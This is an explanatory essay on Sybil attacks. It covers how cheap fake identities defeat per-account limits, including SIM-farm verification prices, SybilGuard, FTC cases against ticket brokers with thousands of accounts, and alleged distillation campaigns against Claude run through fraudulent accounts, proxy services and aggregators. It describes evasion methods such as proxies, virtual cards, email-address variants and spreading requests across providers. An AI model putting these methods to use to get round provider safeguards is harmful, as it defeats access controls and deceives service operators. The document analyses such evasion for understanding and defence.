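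### The price of a phone number

Most large platforms rely on phone companies for identity checks, assuming that a person has only one or two numbers that can receive a code. *SIM farms* get around this by using thousands of SIM cards or virtual numbers to receive codes, which they then sell.

The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, described in December 2025 in *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, measures the price of these verification codes. Its researchers identified seventeen vendors, ranked them by web traffic and focused on the ten largest. From these, they chose vendors that published both prices and stock and sold verifications of comparable quality. The index uses four vendors at any one time, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, or five, according to the index's own *Methodology*. The average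 price gives more weight to offers with more verifications in stock.

The table gives average prices for one verification between July 2024 and July 2025.

| Country of the phone number | Price | Platform, worldwide | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X and Instagram | $0.10 |
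| Russia | $0.08 | Grindr and Shopify | $0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo identification requirements. If they are right, ID checks by phone companies raise the price of a fake account on every platform that relies on phone numbers. The comparison cannot separate the effect of these requirements from that of expensive SIM cards.

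WhatsApp and Telegram show users' phone numbers, so a foreign number can expose a fake account. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices for verifying accounts with local numbers rose by an average of 15 per cent on WhatsApp and 12 per cent on Telegram. The researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can be used in another.

These are asking prices for a code, and a code does not always produce a working account. The team verified US Facebook accounts in 21 per cent of attempts with one large provider and more than 90 per cent with another. The difference was largely due to virtual numbers, which often carry data showing that they belong to a business service, whereas numbers on physical SIM cards look like those of ordinary customers. The index also leaves out vendors that hide their prices and the private networks that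 governments may run.

Any of these prices can be used as *k*, the cost of an identity, in the break-even inequality. Suppose that a free service gives each account an allowance worth $2 and requires an American phone number, which costs 26 cents. The principal gains $1.74 on each extra account that the operator never finds. If the operator's only penalty is closing accounts before their owners use the allowance, it has to catch more than 87 per cent of them to make splitting unprofitable. If 21 per cent of attempts succeed and the buyer also pays for failed ones, a working account costs about $1.24, and catching 39 per cent would be enough. A Japanese number costs more than the allowance is worth, but requiring a number does not prevent splitting if the service also accepts numbers from cheaper countries.

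Governments can also raise the price. In April 2025 the United Kingdom became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms. Russia banned third parties from registering accounts, and by September 2025 vendors had stopped selling verifications for Russian numbers, though they still sold them for other countries' numbers.

### Work, stake and fees

Douceur's puzzles are a form of *proof of work*, in which each identity has to use computing power. They favour whoever has the fastest hardware, and they lose their effect over time. Levine and colleagues point out that the hardware is mostly a one-time purchase, so an attacker can build up identities gradually even if each test is hard. An attacker can get around puzzles that only humans can solve by showing them to visitors of another website, who solve them to get in.

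Under *proof of stake*, participants deposit money, and their influence is proportional to the deposit. As with any proportional rule, splitting the deposit across identities gains nothing, but the rule doesn't give each person an equal share. A rate limit based on stake would let a customer with 100 times the money do 100 times as much.

Neither method helps much when an attacker needs only a few identities. Two are enough to attack users' anonymity in Tor, a network that passes messages through volunteers' computers to hide who is communicating with whom.

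An operator can also charge a fee for each identity. Levine and colleagues found recurring fees more effective than one-time fees. For many applications, a recurring fee makes the cost of an attack grow in proportion to the number of identities in the system, while a one-time fee keeps it constant.

Entry fees can fail when some members value money much less than others. Friedman and Resnick describe a group in which wealthy members value money at a hundredth of what poor members do. Suppose that each member stays for ten rounds on average and gains at most 1 unit per round. A poor member will not pay more than 10 units to join. A wealthy member who cheats gains 1 unit and has a nine-in-ten chance of staying for the next round, which would require buying a new name. The fee must therefore exceed about 111 units to deter wealthy members from cheating, which is far more than poor members will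 pay.

### Newcomers pay for cheap names

Friedman and Resnick's main result concerns groups in which new names are free. In their model, a large population meets in random pairs, round after round. If both partners cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Everyone can see the past actions taken under each name.

When people have to keep their names, they can cooperate almost all the time, because they can punish a cheat in the next round. If they can change names freely, a cheat can return under a new one, and the others cannot tell the cheat from a genuine newcomer. The group could threaten to stop cooperating forever after a single offence, but then one mistake or one malicious member would end cooperation for everyone.

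A sturdier arrangement is for newcomers to "pay their dues" by cooperating with established members, who cheat them in some rounds. Members who change names have to pay the dues again, and they lose enough by this to deter cheating. If a tenth of the members leave and are replaced each round, established members have to cheat the newcomers they meet in about 58 per cent of rounds. The average gain falls from 1 to about 0.95 per round, and the loss falls on newcomers who have done nothing wrong. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does substantially better in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes.

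Sellers on eBay sometimes waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, but shipped to established buyers at once. An online service can similarly give new accounts a small allowance and raise it after a period of good conduct. A principal who wants ten full allowances then has to keep ten accounts in good standing for that period, but every honest newcomer has to wait too.

Past good behavior does not reliably predict future behavior if the eventual gain from misbehaving is large. Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues (2008), in *SybilGuard*, point out that fake identities can behave well at first and attack later. In a backup system, throwing away someone's files does much more harm than the benefit of having stored them earlier.

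### Friendship as a scarce resource

SybilGuard, a system designed by Yu and colleagues, relies on the difficulty of gaining people's trust. Its participants form a network in which each link connects two people who trust each other and have agreed on a secret key outside the system, for example by phone. A malicious user can invent any number of identities and link them to each other, but a link from one of them to an honest person, which Yu and colleagues call an *attack edge*, requires that person's trust.

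Each participant creates a fixed random table that pairs each incoming link with an outgoing one, so they always forward messages from one friend to the same next friend. The tables define routes through the network, and two routes that follow the same link in the same direction stay together from then on. Each participant starts one route along each of their links, and everyone on a route keeps a list of the participants whose routes reach them.

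A participant accepts a stranger if at least half of the participant's own routes cross one of the stranger's. Routes between honest people usually cross if they are long enough. Routes from invented identities can reach the honest part of the network only through an attack edge, where they merge. The lists have room for only one identity at each step along a merged route, so each attack edge lets in at most *w* fake identities, where *w* is the route length. With *g* attack edges, an honest participant will very probably accept at most *g* × *w* fake identities.

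In a network of a million people, *w* is about 2,000, so ten attack edges can let in up to 20,000 fake identities, 2 per cent of the total. This bound works well for a system that can tolerate a large minority of dishonest participants, and it stays below the number of honest people until there are about 500 attack edges. It protects a cap on each identity much less well, because one deceived friend could, at worst, give a malicious user 2,000 allowances.

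The guarantee assumes that the network is well connected, so that a fairly short random walk can end almost anywhere, and that people are careful about whom they trust. Yu and colleagues suggest that each person keep to about 30 links, which limits the damage when an attacker takes over someone's computer. In their simulations, the system rejected a few per cent of honest participants. Levine and colleagues doubt that people will bother to exchange keys, and note that a person may have few friends who use a particular service.

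### One person, one pseudonym

*Proof of personhood* tries to establish that each identity belongs to a different living person without revealing who that person is. In a version outlined by Friedman and Resnick, a trusted intermediary issues each person one certificate for each "arena", such as a group of discussion forums. They compare this to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. The intermediary checks the name on the outside, makes sure that this person has not applied before, and signs. The carbon paper copies the signature onto a letter that names the applicant's chosen pseudonym, which the intermediary never sees. Other members can verify the signature without learning the person's real name.

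The arena in which a person keeps one pseudonym has to be wide enough to stop people from starting over in a neighboring arena. But a wider arena lets others connect more of a person's activities. For example, a member of Alcoholics Anonymous may not want to use the same pseudonym there and in an online shop.

Ford and Strauss (2008) proposed checking that identities belong to different people at "pseudonym parties", where people meet in person and each receives one virtual persona. If all the parties take place at the same hour, nobody can attend two, which satisfies Douceur's condition that tests be simultaneous. People also differ much less than computers in how many places they can be at once. The scheme requires everyone to attend and somebody trustworthy to run each party.

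All these schemes count people, so they cannot limit a person who runs many AI agents under one pseudonym unless the service adds up the agents' activity. They also cannot detect when someone uses a pseudonym that another person obtained. Employees of American securities dealers have bid for Treasury notes in their own names and passed the notes to their firms, although Friedman and Resnick expected most people to be very reluctant to let others use their true identity. A pseudonym is easier to lend than a true identity because it hides its owner's name.

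## Ticket limits and resellers with thousands of accounts

Concert organisers often price tickets well below what some fans would pay, so sellers limit each buyer, usually to between four and eight tickets. Professional resellers, known as *brokers*, get past these limits by buying through many accounts, then sell the tickets at the market price. India's share operators profited from a similar gap between offer and market prices. Since August 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, has sued at least three brokers over this practice. It has also sued Ticketmaster, the largest American ticket seller, for allegedly tolerating it.

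### How a seller enforces the limit

According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) against the broker Elite Events, a menu on Ticketmaster's website stops buyers from selecting more tickets than the posted limit. The menu applies only to a single transaction, so Ticketmaster also compares details across purchases. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) against another broker, Key Investment Group, lists these details, and the table shows how that broker allegedly got past each check.

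| What Ticketmaster checks | What Key Investment Group allegedly used |
|---|---|
| Name, billing address and account | Thousands of invented names and addresses, and accounts of friends, relatives and strangers |
| Card number, since 2021 | Thousands of numbers, including virtual ones that need no plastic card |
| Internet address | Proxy services, which pass traffic through other computers |
| Code sent by text message | Hundreds of SIM cards in devices that hold dozens at a time and help collect the codes automatically |

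These checks aggregate purchases by matching details, and their weakness is that the buyer supplies most of those details. The penalty is also small. Ticketmaster's posted policy, until at least July 2025, let it cancel orders that broke the limit and refund the face value without the fees. A broker whose orders were canceled therefore lost the fees and the expected profit but got most of the money back.

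### What an extra allowance is worth

A broker gains from a second account only if tickets resell for more than they cost at the box office. According to the FTC, Key Investment Group paid about $745,000 for 2,280 tickets to 38 Taylor Swift concerts in 2023 and resold them for $1.96 million, a gain of about $534 per ticket. At that rate, an account that bought its limit of six tickets gained about $3,200.

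One ticket broker handed out flyers in Baltimore offering $5 to anyone who opened a Ticketmaster account under a new email address and shared the password. The broker paid another $5 to $20 each time the account received a code for Verified Fan, Ticketmaster's early sales for registered fans. An account with one code therefore cost $10 to $25. That is much more than the few cents some vendors charge to verify a fake account, but the broker could reuse the account for other concerts.

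Most concerts were far less profitable. The broker gained $20,901 on 1,530 tickets for a Bruce Springsteen show, about $75 for each of the 277 accounts it used. On 321,286 tickets to 3,261 performances, it gained about $5.7 million, or $17.62 a ticket, before paying for staff, software and accounts. Its gain on the Swift tickets was more than a fifth as large, from less than 1 per cent as many tickets.

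An organiser could end the splitting by charging the resale price, but then many of the fans it wanted to reach could not afford tickets. It could also print the buyer's name on each ticket and check it at the door. Extra accounts would then be little use to a broker, but a fan who fell ill could not pass the ticket on to a friend.

### Key Investment Group's accounts

The FTC sued Key Investment Group, its affiliates and three of its managers on 18 August 2025. It alleges that between November 2022 and December 2023 they bought at least 379,776 tickets from Ticketmaster for nearly $57 million and resold a portion of them for about $64 million. The difference of about $7 million understates the profit on that portion, because the $57 million also covers other tickets. The FTC also alleges that the broker created, bought or otherwise obtained more than 13,000 accounts between late 2020 and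 early 2024.

The table compares four concerts from the two complaints.

| Broker and concert | Limit | Accounts | Tickets | Tickets per account | Most that the accounts could buy within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key Investment Group, Taylor Swift, March 2023 | 6 | 49 | 273 | 5.6 | 294 |
| Key Investment Group, Bruce Springsteen, September 2023 | 4 | 277 | 1,530 | 5.5 | 1,108 |
| Elite Events, Benson Boone, October 2024 | 6 | 55 | 327 | 5.9 | 330 |
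| Elite Events, Metallica, May 2025 | 2, 4 or 6, depending on the sale | Over 75 | 277 | Under 3.7 | Depends on the sale |

The 49 accounts that bought Swift tickets could all have stayed within the limit of six. Elite Events also bought nearly as many tickets as its accounts allowed, since buying 327 tickets at six per account takes at least 55 accounts.

At least 422 of the Springsteen tickets, however, must have gone to accounts that had already used their allowance of four. The FTC does not explain how this happened. The buyers may have used some accounts for a second transaction, which Ticketmaster's menu would not have stopped.

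For the Metallica concert, fan club members could buy four tickets each, students two per account and the general public six. Elite bought 113 of its 277 tickets in the first two days, when only the fan club sale was open. Any account that bought five of those 113 would have broken the limit, even though the average per account was below four.

### The Elite Events settlement

Elite Events, a Georgia company that also called itself Smart Scalpers, recruited hundreds of people, many of them in Egypt and the Philippines, to buy tickets as "pullers". It advertised pay of $400 to $600 for buying 80 to 120 tickets in a good week, or about $5 a ticket. Elite created accounts for new pullers or collected their passwords, and it supplied virtual cards and proxy services. One puller opened 28 Ticketmaster accounts with 28 email addresses. A company guide explained how to get several accounts out of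 one Gmail address by putting full stops in different places.

In November 2024, when tickets to a Tate McRae concert were on sale, Elite's chief operations officer told more than fifty workers to "buy all we can". Anyone who had already bought tickets was to use a new account, card number and email address. Elite bought 409 tickets for $50 to $75 each through at least 55 accounts and resold them for about $120 to $200 each.

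Some of Elite's accounts were in the real names of pullers who had in effect lent the company their identities. Checking that each name belonged to a real person would not have exposed these accounts.

The FTC filed its complaint on 27 July 2026 together with a settlement, in which Elite and its two owners neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) sets a penalty of $10,758,000 but suspends all except $300,000. The FTC said the defendants could not pay the full amount, which will become due immediately if they lied about their finances.

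According to the complaint, Elite made more than $3.5 million in profit, or about $40 a ticket, on 86,869 tickets to events where it exceeded the limit. The full penalty comes to about $124 a ticket, but the $300,000 comes to $3.45. A broker who expected to pay $3.45 a ticket would still find splitting worthwhile.

The restrictions on future business may matter more. The order bars the owners from buying tickets online in any names but their own and from asking anyone else to buy for them. They must also keep records of every ticket they buy or sell online. This leaves the company with two identities, although the order has legal force only once a judge has signed it.

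### Whom does a limit bind?

A limit of six tickets could apply to an account, a person, a household or a company. Suppose 50 employees of a broker each have one genuine account, and each buys six tickets for the company with its money. If the limit applies to accounts or individuals, all 300 tickets are within it. Only employees who live together would exceed a household limit. If the limit applies to the company, 294 of the tickets are over it.

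Ticketmaster gave conflicting guidance on buying with several accounts. Its policy required each account to be "linked to a unique individual" and prohibited using several accounts to exceed a limit. But in February 2024 a support employee wrote that the limit "is applied per account" and that purchases with different accounts and cards were within the guidelines.

The support worker was answering a message that Key Investment Group had sent under the name Luis Koch. Koch said he was a ticket broker and had bought 61 tickets to a Bad Bunny concert with a limit of six. The FTC says he used 19 accounts. He asked Ticketmaster to cancel the orders, and the support worker replied that the organiser was not allowing refunds but he could resell the tickets.

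The broker already knew that the FTC was investigating it, so it may have wanted a written answer for its defence. Even so, Ticketmaster's answer about how the limit worked contradicted its policy at the time. Ticketmaster's current policy, in force since August 2025, prohibits using multiple accounts, payment methods or addresses to get around a limit. AXS, a rival seller, refers to what "one customer or household" may buy and reserves the right to add up purchases from several online sessions.

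The FTC treats Elite as having exceeded the limit at any event for which the firm bought more than eight tickets in total, however many pullers bought them. Futures regulators also add up the positions of people who act together, but they have a written rule for it. Ticket sellers' policies cover people who buy for a common employer in much less detail.

### Does the BOTS Act reach human buyers?

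Congress passed the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act in 2016. Section (a)(1)(A) makes it unlawful to "circumvent a security measure, access control system, or other technological control or measure" that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted limits or the order in which people may buy. Section (a)(1)(B) prohibits selling tickets obtained this way if the person selling them took part in the evasion, could control it, or knew or should have known about it. The Act covers public events at venues that hold more than 200 people. It does not forbid exceeding a ticket limit in itself, so a buyer must get around a technical control to break the law, whereas splitting cash deposits is an offence because of the depositor's purpose.

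The BOTS Act's name suggests a law against *bots*, programs that buy tickets automatically. The FTC accused brokers of using automated software in the first three cases under the Act, which it settled in January 2021, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Files First BOTS Act Cases* (2021). The Justice Department announced a penalty of $11.2 million against one of the brokers, Just In Time Tickets.

Key Investment Group says it uses people, not bots. In July 2025, a month before the FTC sued, the company asked a federal court in Maryland to block the expected case. It accused the FTC of treating the routine use of several Ticketmaster accounts "as if it were the same as running ticket-buying bots", TicketNews (2025) reported. The company later added in its *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that Ticketmaster had known about and approved the company's conduct since at least 2018.

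Chief Judge George Russell rejected the motion on 28 April 2026. His *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) for the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland notes that the Act's text applies to "any person" and never mentions bots. A law's title cannot narrow its plain words, and people working together can do the same harm as a program. Two senators, one of whom drafted the Act, told the court they had not meant to limit it to bots.

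He also rejected the argument that the law was too vague for people to understand if they did not use bots. He held that the Act's reach does not depend on how vigorously a seller enforces its policies, and he left for later the factual question of whether Ticketmaster had condoned the purchases.

At this stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation. The ruling therefore does not decide whether using several accounts, proxies and SIM cards circumvented a control. To win civil penalties, the FTC must also show that the company knew, or should have known, that it was breaking the law. It alleges that a card issuer warned the company about the Act in 2021 and that a review commissioned by one of the company's banks questioned its use of invented accounts in 2022.

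*FTC Must Face Ticketers' Challenge To Its BOTS Act Case* (Koenig, 2026) reports that on the same day the judge refused to end the company's own suit against the FTC and rejected the agency's claim of sovereign immunity, the government's general protection from being sued. The latest step listed in Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC et al* came on 11 May, when the FTC asked him to reconsider because he had not addressed its main argument. By then, no court had decided whether Key Investment Group broke the law.

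### Sellers who gain when buyers break their limits

Ticketmaster collects a fee when it first sells a ticket and another when someone resells the ticket on its platform. At 20 per cent each time, for example, it would earn $20 on a $100 ticket and another $50 if a broker resold that ticket there for $250. It earns no resale fee when brokers resell elsewhere, as Elite did on StubHub and other sites.

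The FTC's complaint against Key Investment Group included an internal Ticketmaster slide from 2018 about possible action against brokers who broke the company's rule on fictitious accounts. The slide included a warning of "serious negative economic impact" if Ticketmaster moved to a limit of eight tickets across the board. It listed five brokers who together had 6,345 accounts and 246,407 concert tickets. Key Investment Group had the most accounts, 3,188.

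According to the slide, the potential loss from the five brokers was about $7.7 million in ticket sales and $959,000 in operating income. Ticketmaster had therefore already done the hard part of aggregation, which is matching accounts to brokers. The slide shows that the company weighed enforcement against its own income, but one slide that the FTC selected isn't enough to establish why the company took or rejected any particular step.

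Another broker on the slide was Reps & Company, with 1,074 accounts. In October 2026 the FTC sued a San Diego broker called REPS & Company. The FTC alleges that the firm used about 1,300 accounts to buy 7,624 tickets to a single Beyoncé concert in 2023, or about 5.9 per account, and made about $833,000 on them, according to ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues ticket broker for allegedly violating purchase limits*. When sellers blocked purchases, employees allegedly made small changes to names or addresses and tried again. These allegations are also unproven.

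The FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation, in September 2025. They allege that the companies ignored brokers with thousands of fake accounts, avoided stronger controls and gave brokers software to manage their resales (Houghton, 2026, *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*).

Live Nation's *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) argues that the BOTS Act exists to help ticket sellers fight scalpers. The company contends that ticket holders, not Ticketmaster, sell tickets on its resale platform, and that the FTC has not identified any ticket that a broker obtained by getting around a particular control. It also argues that knowing that some brokers used several accounts, or held more tickets than the limit allowed, does not by itself violate the Act.

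Music Business Worldwide's *Live Nation says court ruling against ticket broker supports the company's bid* (2026) reported that, after the Maryland ruling, Live Nation argued that the judge had described Ticketmaster as the victim, and that the Maryland case concerned circumvention while its own case concerned resale. The FTC's two positions are compatible, because a seller can run checks that stop an ordinary fan from buying a seventh ticket and still ignore evidence from those checks that a broker has 3,000 accounts. But the more evidence the FTC finds that Ticketmaster let brokers through, the more easily a broker can argue that there was no real control to circumvent.

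In September 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the California case. Live Nation now has to hand over internal data and messages, which may show how often it linked a broker's accounts and what it did next. Houghton reports that Ticketmaster still calls the lawsuit misguided and expects it to fail.

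## Accounts at AI model providers

Companies that run large AI models sell access over the internet and know most customers only as accounts. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, limits how much each account may use in a given period because its computers can answer only so many requests. For national security reasons, it does not sell Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Customers also may not use Claude's answers to train a competing model without permission.

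In 2026 Anthropic accused several Chinese AI developers of using thousands of fake accounts to get around these rules. Anthropic's access ban covers these developers, so they need false identities to get in at all, and more to replace the accounts that Anthropic closes, even if they never reach a usage cap. The number of accounts therefore does not show how many they opened because of a cap.

### Training one model on another's answers

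In *distillation*, developers train a "student" model to answer like a stronger "teacher" model, using the teacher's answers to many questions. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions.

A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published by NDTV as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, describes a small project of this kind. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen.

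A developer can keep an answer and train any number of models on it. Under a cap of 100 requests a day, one account could collect 5,000 answers in 50 days, so a cap does little against a project of that size. Caps matter more against campaigns that collect millions of answers.

### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic made its first detailed accusations on 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It claimed that three Chinese companies had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of nearly 700 per account. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic gave no dates for the campaigns, so the daily rate is unknown.

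Anthropic next accused Alibaba of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities. In a letter sent to two senators on 10 June, the company claimed that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld, 2026).

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. Anthropic now attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot between May and July. It attributed over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, and over 3.4 million to Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, in 17 days of June and July.

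All these figures come from Anthropic, and outsiders cannot check them because only Anthropic has the records. Anthropic also says that Alibaba used Claude to develop its internal software and research tools, but does not say whether the 151 million exchanges include that work.

### Two account counts for Alibaba

In June Anthropic counted almost 25,000 Alibaba accounts, and in September "more than 3,500". The September figure is the number of accounts Alibaba was using when its traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, while the June figure appears to cover every account used over 45 days. Alibaba would have gone through 25,000 accounts in that time if 3,500 had been active each day and each had lasted a little over six days before Anthropic closed it.

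That explanation is an inference, because Anthropic did not mention the June count in September. It said Alibaba had two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first pool, of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second, whose size Anthropic did not give. For the June count to fit, Alibaba would have needed about 20,000 accounts in the second pool or many accounts outside both pools.

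Alibaba averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day up to 5 June, for a total of 28.8 million. Even if all of those fell in May and early June, more than 120 million remain for the last 56 days of the period, or about 2.2 million a day. Unless Anthropic later attributed more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba, the campaign's daily volume more than tripled after Anthropic had identified it.

### What a cap would have done

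The table shows the cases for which Anthropic gave both volumes and account counts.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | Under 6 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | About 26 |
| Zhipu, ten days in June | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
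| Alibaba, peak day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | Up to about 860 |

Zhipu's row covers only the traffic that Anthropic counted exactly. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges to the company in those ten days, or about 1,100 per account per day if they all went through the 273 accounts.

Alibaba's 151 million exchanges over 92 days average about 470 per account per day, but this assumes that Alibaba only ever had the 3,500 accounts in use at the peak. The peak day gives a more reliable figure because its exchange and account counts are from the same time.

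Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly passed 300,000 requests from its own customers to Claude and presented the answers as those of its own model, Kimi. Each account sent fewer than six requests a day, like an occasional user, so a cap of 100 a day would have changed nothing. Under a cap of five, the 5,380 accounts could still have sent about 27,000 of the 30,000 daily requests, and another 620 accounts would have covered the rest. The same cap would have made an honest customer wait until the next day to ask a sixth question.

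At Alibaba's peak, a cap of 100 exchanges per account per day would have limited its 3,500 accounts to 350,000 exchanges a day. Alibaba would have needed 30,000 accounts to send 3 million, which may have been within reach, since Anthropic had already counted almost 25,000 in the spring. The cap would also have hurt paying customers, since a programmer who leaves an AI agent working on a long task can easily send hundreds of requests in a day.

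These averages may understate how busy the accounts were. Many belonged to *proxy services*, which resell access to Claude in countries where it is not available. Anthropic says one such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. An account that sent six requests a day for Moonshot may have sent hundreds for other people, and all of them would count toward a usage cap.

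Sharing accounts also makes them cheaper, because the proxy service's customers split the cost of each identity. Anthropic found that some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

### How Anthropic linked the accounts

SEBI found the Panchal family's invented investors through shared addresses and the transfers of their shares. Anthropic used similar connections to link DeepSeek's accounts, which shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times, probably to spread the load and avoid detection.

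The content of the requests also exposed accounts. A single request for help with data analysis is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, suggest that someone is collecting training data.

Requests also carry *metadata*, such as the internet address they came from. Anthropic says it used this information to trace requests to particular researchers at DeepSeek, and that it also matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other firms had seen the same actors on their platforms, and the timing of MiniMax's traffic fit the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

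Most of these signs are weak evidence by themselves, because a company's employees may all pay with one card and students on the same course may ask nearly identical questions. Several signs together are much stronger evidence, and Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence. But it has not published an error rate, and customers it links by mistake cannot easily prove they are unconnected.

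Moonshot made its accounts harder to link by using several types of account. Forwarding customers' requests, as Moonshot did later, also makes it less useful to check for repeated questions, because the requests come from thousands of people who want different things. The shared network that carries the requests may then be the best remaining sign that the accounts are connected.

Anthropic says it now tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together, instead of banning them one by one. This raises the expected penalty for each extra account. Keeping a second pool of accounts with no visible connection to the first, as Alibaba apparently did, limits how many accounts an organisation loses.

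Smaller operators also recover quickly. In May 2026 Anthropic banned all the accounts it could connect to a platform that gave life-science researchers access to Claude from regions where the company does not offer it. The operator was back within days, and within weeks it was using consumer subscriptions registered to new identities.

### Several providers and no single view

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint cybersecurity advisory accusing six Chinese AI companies of distilling several American companies' models since at least late 2024. The agencies said that the six, Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai, deliberately spread their requests over "multiple providers, platforms, and pathways" so that no one company would see the whole campaign.

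A request can reach a model directly, through a cloud company that resells the model, or through an *aggregator*, a service that offers many companies' models through one account. The agencies say that aggregators automatically obscure details about the user. Grey-market proxy services, known as "transfer stations", are another route. The accused companies used software that switched routes when a provider blocked one.

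Suppose a company sends 900,000 requests a day, split equally among three providers, and reaches each provider equally through direct accounts, a cloud company and an aggregator. Each provider receives 300,000 requests, but only 100,000 come from accounts whose payment details it holds. For the rest, it relies on the customer information that the cloud company or aggregator passes on. The banks that dealt with Archegos were in a similar position, since each knew only its own part of the firm's bets.

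A developer may not need its own accounts. Anthropic says that the Chinese company SenseTime bought records of conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through intermediaries. It also says that MiniMax used a shell company to set up a proxy service that sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, probably to collect its customers' exchanges. The people who sent these requests wanted the answers for themselves, so a provider could not tell, even from perfect records of their behaviour, that someone else was going to train a model on those answers.

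Using many accounts can also save money. The agencies say that the accused companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. Because a subscription has a fixed monthly price, people who share one can use its full allowance and pay less per request.

### The replies from China

None of the accused companies appears to have answered the claims in detail. Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the June letter or the September report, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba also did not respond to the American broadcaster CNBC, whose story appears in Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*.

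In July 2026, a White House official accused Moonshot of distilling Claude to build Kimi K3, a model released that month. China's Ministry of Commerce responded that the American accusations "lack any actual evidence, have no legal backing," and amount to a double standard, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The ministry also claimed that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

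It made similar points the day after the agencies' advisory. It called distillation a neutral technique that developers use around the world and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, according to the state-run Global Times (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

Even if distillation is common practice, that does not address the allegation that the companies used false identities and stolen payment cards. Chinese officials were slightly more open in private, saying at meetings with American officials in July that they could act where conduct amounted to theft of intellectual property, but they made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters.

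### Doubts about scale and effect

Anthropic has an interest in how readers interpret its figures because it supports American limits on selling advanced chips to China and argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for them. It has also claimed that much of the accused companies' rapid progress depended on American models, which would make the chip limits look more effective than that progress suggests.

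The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. Either the dates or the list must be wrong, although that does not disprove the rest of the agencies' account.

Some of the evidence about Kimi K3 was public. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the research organisation Redwood Research, found that the model identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This fits the accusation, but a model can also pick up the name from text written by Claude that other people posted online. Other researchers said there was no evidence for the claims, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations, according to *AI experts blast US claims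 of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026).

The companies' gains are also uncertain. The Reuters review concluded that distillation can preserve selected skills in a cheaper model but cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for computing power. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but gives no measurements. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published figures, which count requests, do not measure how much China's wider AI industry relies on distillation.

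The accusations influence policy anyway. In April, White House official Michael Kratsios wrote that distillation lets foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). An analyst quoted in ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems* said such beliefs shape American policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

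### Checking customers' identities

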